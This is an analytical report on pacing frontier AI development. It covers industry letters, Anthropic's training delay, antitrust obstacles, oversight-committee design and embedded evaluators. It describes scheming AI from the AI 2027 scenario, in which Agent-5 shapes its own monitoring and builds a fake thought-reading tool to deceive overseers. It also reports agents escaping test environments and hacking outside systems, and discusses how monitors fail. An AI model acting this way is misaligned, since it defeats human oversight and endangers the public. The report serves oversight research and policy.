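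A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the full text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Few if any came from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI.

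The statement drew prominent signatories but only a small share of the companies' staff. One count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, lists 267 of the 1,134 first-day signatories as anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so staff at those two companies were not defying management by signing.

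On 3 September, sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on developers to act without waiting for Washington by setting up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They reasoned that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

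Nine days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that those in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models show plenty of it, so he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

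The White House accord of 29 September did not put this plan into effect. Six companies signed it, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

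### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually needs the most compute. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. No security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

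Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make its successors more capable. This gives staff time to notice a problem, and the company can still use the model for other things. The wait is a version of one Amodei has suggested for the whole industry.

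The company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thought this was another sign that the company was making real sacrifices.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. Another commenter asked whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want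 better evidence, such as a report from embedded evaluators.

RogerDearnaley also suggested why Anthropic doesn't stop altogether. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they develop it quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then look like a mistake to them. But every company can believe it is the safest developer, and at most one of them can be right.

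Amodei hopes to influence other companies by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic's commitment to let in evaluators may have had a similar effect. Within hours of the September essay, Altman said OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence that competitors would match a delay.

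### Objections

Critics on the left and right suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry", and everyone should be "deeply suspicious" (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). The subtitle of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, dismissed the September accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*,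 2026).

A slowdown alone would probably not protect the leading companies. Ferguson worries about a more dangerous combination, in which those companies stop competing with one another while expensive rules keep everyone else out. They could then all keep their position without pressure from rivals.

Others think the companies are naive about China, whose developers might not slow down. The July signatories asked for an international effort partly for this reason, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thinks it could start with just the US and China. Amodei wants to keep export controls and says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is long enough for a six-week delay, but the "extra year or two" in his September essay would fit only if China also slowed down or fell further behind.

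It also seems odd for companies to ask someone else to stop them. President Trump questioned why their leaders would want regulation that he said could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the July statement "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

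The two-company game makes the request less odd, since a company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still race if nobody else will. But Anthropic has now shown that a leading developer can wait six weeks, which makes it harder for the others to claim that competition leaves them no choice.

### When an agreement to slow down would be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few types, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning regardless of the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause might count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to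 develop or release products.

The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and the most risk if the companies sign a formal contract with each other. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a contract between the companies, though one company's failed test would still hold up another's product.

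Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make each company trust the others to slow down, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

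The first such case came six days later, on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court. They claimed that an illegal slowdown deal would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs point to the executives' replies to Amodei's essay and to the July statement. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they built the complaint from public statements. This evidence looks weak, since an executive can praise a competitor's essay without promising to delay a model.

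The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down individually. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Courts have long protected such requests. A week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a test environment again. Such a pause raises no antitrust problem if the company decides on it alone.

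Companies that want to coordinate can ask for clearance beforehand. The Justice Department can say in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. Neither response prevents customers or state attorneys general from suing. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new ones, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes.

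Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety but would welcome guidance or a business review letter. One said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks existing routes leave more room for coordination than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about sharing test methods and reporting incidents, since these don't restrict any company's output.

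Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act offer stronger protection, because companies that carry them out have a defence even against private antitrust suits. The president would have to find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no option less harmful to competition would work. These agreements might cover a slowdown intended to protect model weights from foreign spies, but the administration would have to want a slowdown.

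The present administration apparently doesn't favour an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin. Besides Ferguson's criticism, there is a Law360 report headlined *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. An American waiver wouldn't resolve the antitrust question in Europe, where Constantin notes that companies have nobody to ask for one.

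Felstead's preferred solution is a law that makes developers stop at specified levels of capability. Companies that obey the law are not conspiring, but the slowdown would no longer be voluntary.

### Two halts in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared, for example, that bacteria might acquire new resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from cancer viruses. Scientists appear to have complied, although nobody had legal power to enforce the request. Anyone who ignored it would have risked their reputation and perhaps their grants.

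The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The next year the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the institutions it funded.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House suspended new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials could enforce the pause by withholding grants, but could only ask privately funded researchers to join. Around twenty projects stopped at first, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted some of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special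 review for such research.

In both cases, biologists went back to work once they had a procedure for deciding which experiments were acceptable. AI developers have no comparable procedure for deciding when a more capable model is safe enough to train, so a pause without one could drag on or end arbitrarily.

Frontier AI has fewer participants than molecular biology had in 1974, which should make coordination easier, but the difference in money is much larger. Recombinant DNA had almost no commercial value during the moratorium, and Genentech, which first turned it into a major business, opened in 1976. Scientists who waited mostly risked losing credit for a discovery. The gain-of-function pause affected a small set of research grants. By contrast, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

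Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. Corporate researchers already dominate frontier AI, and no public funder has the influence over them that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists. Investors and chip suppliers have some influence, but they profit from faster development.

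## What would an oversight committee need in order to decide well?

An oversight committee will often have to act on a danger before anyone can prove that it exists. To do that well, it needs evidence unfiltered by management, technical staff who can check it, a voting rule suited to emergencies, and authority over both the company's releases and its internal use of its models. No American body has all of these today.

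### What OpenBrain's committee can see

In *AI 2027*, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee in a hurry and leaves the company's management in place. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off after employees protest. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the chief executive "feigns neutrality" before the vote while proposing a compromise that lets the work continue. If executives held five of the ten seats and voted together, the officials could not win a majority without them.

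The committee hears from both sides, which is better than relying on a summary by management. But it seems to have no technical staff at that point, so its members must choose between two groups of OpenBrain employees. Much of the evidence also passes through systems that Agent-4 helps to run, since it handles the company's network security. Weaker models monitor Agent-4, but this takes a lot of compute. With 1% of the company's compute, a monitoring model that needs a tenth as much compute as Agent-4 could check only about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

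In the race ending, Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, largely designs its own monitoring system. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but always reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

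To catch this, the committee's staff would have to keep frozen copies of earlier models and test them on computers that the newest model doesn't administer, with tools it didn't build. Outside evaluators could also provide information.

Warnings can also fail to reach an organisation's decision-makers when no model is scheming. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching in the cold, because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. NASA officials objected, and four Thiokol managers overruled the engineers. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

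### A decision with illustrative numbers

Suppose that, before any testing, the committee estimates a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. A test gives a warning for 80% of seriously misaligned models (its detection rate) and for 10% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). These numbers and the costs below are illustrative. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be seriously misaligned. The test would give a warning for 80 of those and for 90 of the 900 sound models. After a warning, the chance of serious misalignment is therefore 80 in 170, or about 47%.

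Suppose that stopping a sound model does 10 units of harm, mostly through the lost lead, and continuing with a misaligned one does 50. After the warning, the expected harm is 5.3 from stopping (0.53 × 10) and 23.5 from continuing (0.47 × 50). With these values, the committee should stop whenever the chance of misalignment is above 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%. It should therefore stop here, even though the executives who call the evidence inconclusive are right.

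Members can agree about the test and still vote differently. An executive who rates the harm of each mistake at 10 will stop only if the chance of misalignment is above 50%, and so votes to continue. A member who accepts the original harm ratings but initially put the chance of misalignment at 2% raises it to 14% after the warning, and also votes to continue. Writing down their starting estimates and harm ratings before voting would help members see what they disagree about.

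The executive might accept a short suspension. If two weeks of further testing would settle the question, and the loss from suspending a sound model for that long is only 2, the executive should agree whenever it puts the chance that the model is unsound above 17%.

More tests help if they are independent. A second test of the same quality would raise the 47% to 88% if it also gave a warning, and lower it to 16.5% if it didn't. The two warning signs in the story might have a common innocent cause, in which case the second would add less evidence.

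Even a poor test can be useful. OpenBrain had AI lie detectors before the crisis, but AI companies had ignored them because they gave many false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, a warning would still mean an 18% chance of misalignment, just enough to justify stopping under the original cost assumptions.

The committee also has to know how many tests the company ran. If the company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, a sound model has an 88% chance of failing at least one. Management could also report only the clean results. And if a model can recognise when people are testing it, the detection rate might drop to 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate, and the committee would learn nothing from the result.

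### Votes and powers

At least four committee members want to stop Agent-4 in both endings. If any four could suspend a model for two weeks, after which a majority would decide what to do, the committee would have suspended Agent-4 even in the race ending. A determined minority could abuse this rule, so the committee might allow only one suspension per model unless new evidence appeared. The number four is arbitrary, but it makes sense to require fewer votes for a temporary stop than for a permanent one when wrongly stopping does less harm than wrongly continuing.

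The committee must also be able to meet at short notice. Congress has already created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Defense Department to study where AI is heading and what risks it brings. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), it must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. That schedule is reasonable for long-range planning, but at Agent-4's speed, OpenBrain would make more than twelve years of ordinary algorithmic progress between two meetings.

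Because a model like Agent-4 is dangerous even before release, the committee needs power over how the company uses it internally, which would have to come from a contract or a new law. The committee would also need a plan for running the company without its newest model. OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for security as well as research, so a committee that hasn't arranged a replacement may find it too risky to stop using the model.

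### The White House Accord

The closest the US has come to a general oversight arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, with Elon Musk for xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its text, which describes four layers of control:

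1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether models hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
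4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

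| | Committee in *AI 2027* | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Amended defence contract | Voluntary promise |
| Companies covered | One | Six, each supervising itself |
| Who decides | Company leaders and officials, by vote | Management, under independent directors |
| Role of officials | Members with votes | None specified |
| Sources of evidence | OpenBrain's own researchers and executives | Internal teams and an outside auditor |
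| Internal use of models | The committee can stop it | The company must monitor it and fix problems |
| Penalty for ignoring a warning | None described, but officials can vote | None |

The accord is better than the story's committee in one respect, because an outside auditor reports to the directors. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that nobody has defined who may do the auditing, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or exclude the worst risks from the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from stricter rules about who is qualified, but the gap is real. In the example above, a director who didn't know the test's false-alarm rate or what it covered could not have worked out what a warning meant.

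There is no enforcer either. The administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might cover a company that promised an audit and never had one, but suing over a weak audit would be much harder.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. That seems right for a slowdown, because a board committee that receives an alarming report must see that the company fixes the problem, but nothing obliges the company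 to stop using the model in the meantime.

### How company boards have used their authority

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they hadn't persuaded the staff, and they gave the public little explanation.

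OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay releases. In 2025 the chair, Zico Kolter, wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the committee has prevented something dangerous or has never disagreed with management.

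Directors also can't act on warnings that never reach them. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives who dismiss a warning often also decide what to tell the board.

Advisory boards have less power still. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, asked its AI ethics board in 2022 about a small trial of armed drones for police. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to put such drones in schools. Nine members resigned in protest, and the company paused the project. Resigning worked because the public heard about it, but the public might not hear about a dispute over a secret model.

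### What government bodies could contribute

An oversight committee could borrow technical staff from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But ABC News reports that the center has a budget of only $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research.

The center's leadership has also been unstable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how the Commerce Department reportedly chose a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher as director but reversed the decision during onboarding. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since.

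In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. Both could be true. Direct access to the president would save time in an emergency, but an oversight committee should still receive the test results themselves, not just the White House's account of them.

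The center may get more money. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

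Officials' access to models under the June executive order is poorly suited to a slowdown. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, and that officials from various agencies would review them. A company could use a model like Agent-4 internally for months before officials saw it. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A source told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

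The administration has kept the framework confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the process the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, imposed in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. If so, officials have more influence over releases than the order formally gives them. But companies can't easily appeal informal pressure, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are using it for safety or for something else.

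In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Its members are senior enough to act quickly, but its announced task is to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Coordinating these groups is very different from deciding whether a company should shut down a model.

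The UK's AI Security Institute is better equipped, with a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American center's, and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025 it had tested over 30 advanced models, some of them before release. But it isn't a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't block a model. An American committee could learn from its methods, though it might hesitate to let a foreign government examine a secret model during a crisis.

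### Protecting people who raise the alarm

The committee in *AI 2027* exists because somebody leaked a memo. After the vote in the race ending, the worried researchers keep writing urgent memos, but the company is already ignoring many others. A committee could avoid this by letting any safety researcher brief it directly, without management's permission, and by requiring a written answer to each serious concern.

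Employees also need legal protection, because few would risk most of their family's wealth to stay free to criticise their company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth that much. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects staff who assess major safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly. A federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report a serious danger to public safety connected with their contract, but only if they report it to Congress, inspectors general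 or some other officials, not to newspapers. The whistleblower in the story would therefore probably have had no protection, and if the memo was classified, leaking it might have been a crime.

A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI employees more broadly when they warn federal officials or Congress. But legal protection mostly works after the fact, by getting people their jobs back or compensating them, and it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the warning within weeks.

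### Checks on the committee itself

A committee that can stop the most capable AI can also misuse it. In the AI 2027 scenario, some of the people running OpenBrain are fantasising about taking over the world by the time November 2027 arrives. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the company's models to be loyal to them while appearing to obey everyone else.

The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and it adopts several safeguards. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Orders the committee has formally approved take priority over those from individual project leaders. The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every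 interaction with the models, except consumers' data, so that nobody can secretly use the AI to plot against the others.

The approval rule covers what the Spec says, but a model may not follow its Spec, as happened with Agent-4. Someone with access to the training process could also change a model's behaviour without editing the Spec. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would be harder with Safer-1, because people can read its reasoning in English. The rule therefore depends on the alignment team being able to read the models' reasoning, and on committee members being willing to listen to the team.

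If "full" approval means unanimity, it also makes mistakes hard to correct. If each of 20 members had an independent 95% chance of supporting a necessary change, all of them would agree only 36% of the time. A simple majority would be much faster, but the president can dismiss most of the officials and might control their votes. The president could then need only one ally among the executives to change the Spec.

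Open logs have a different weakness, which is that no staff could read more than a tiny part of them. By February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are thinking at 75 times human speed, which amounts to about 30 million days of human-speed thought every day. The members would therefore depend on AI assistants to read the logs. If the assistants were copies of the model they were checking, a misaligned model could hide its own plotting, so the members would need a separately trained model. Somebody other than the project's administrators would also have to keep a copy of the logs. Even then, the logs would not cover a stolen copy of the weights running elsewhere.

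Even if the safeguards work perfectly, they mostly protect committee members from one another. They wouldn't stop the whole committee from agreeing to keep power for itself. Courts, Congress or the press might stop it, but only if someone outside the committee could also see the Spec and the logs.

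## What can outside reviewers working inside an AI company see, publish and stop?

In late 2026, reviewers from outside organisations work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They can see internal models and records that few outsiders had seen before, and they can publish their conclusions after the company removes confidential material, but they can't stop anything. For a slowdown, they could supply technical evidence that doesn't come from the company's own staff. OpenBrain's committee lacks such evidence in *AI 2027*.

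### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had outside teams look for deception and hacking ability, among other things. *Scheming research*, from the AI safety group Apollo Research, lists the group's July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly working against its developers).

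Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version miss some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual during it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the problem.

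METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, which its later work supports. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Testing a model could not have revealed these weaknesses, because they were in the companies' monitoring.

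METR also tried assessing whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The developers explained how they used and monitored these models, then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Embedded evaluators also work on the company's premises, where they can ask follow-up questions when an answer surprises them.

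### METR's access at Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started. Six METR employees have a workspace, Anthropic equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

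Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal trade secrets. Its solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Accenture is a business partner of Anthropic and helps its own clients adopt Claude. This partnership fits poorly with the independence Anthropic says it wants, even if Claude brings in only a small part of Accenture's revenue.

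### The pilots at OpenAI

Ten days after Altman matched Amodei's promise, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is common practice for software vulnerabilities, where early publication helps attackers. It makes less sense when evaluators find that a company should stop using a model, since there may be no quick fix.

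On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them or their successors. It will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

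METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results.) OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. These details come from OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

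Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

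Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

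The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Duration | Ongoing, announced in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
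| Payment | None for its first assessment, but free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | None, but OpenAI covers compute and equipment |
| Conflict rules | No shares in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period | As for Apollo Research, and OpenAI screens the staff |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
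| Disputes | Anthropic decides on redactions, and METR can disclose how they affect its findings | OpenAI has a dispute procedure, and Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits on its work | Appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of its foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for a slowdown. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but it can publish findings only about models that OpenAI has released. If OpenAI had a model like Agent-4, Transluce could not publish its findings until the model was released, and in the story the danger comes before that.

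Transluce will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, so a warning could get past management by at least one route. How much that helps depends on the directors. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and would handle such a warning, is one of the two who don't, so he has less of a conflict of interest than most of his fellow directors.

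### Who can talk to the evaluators

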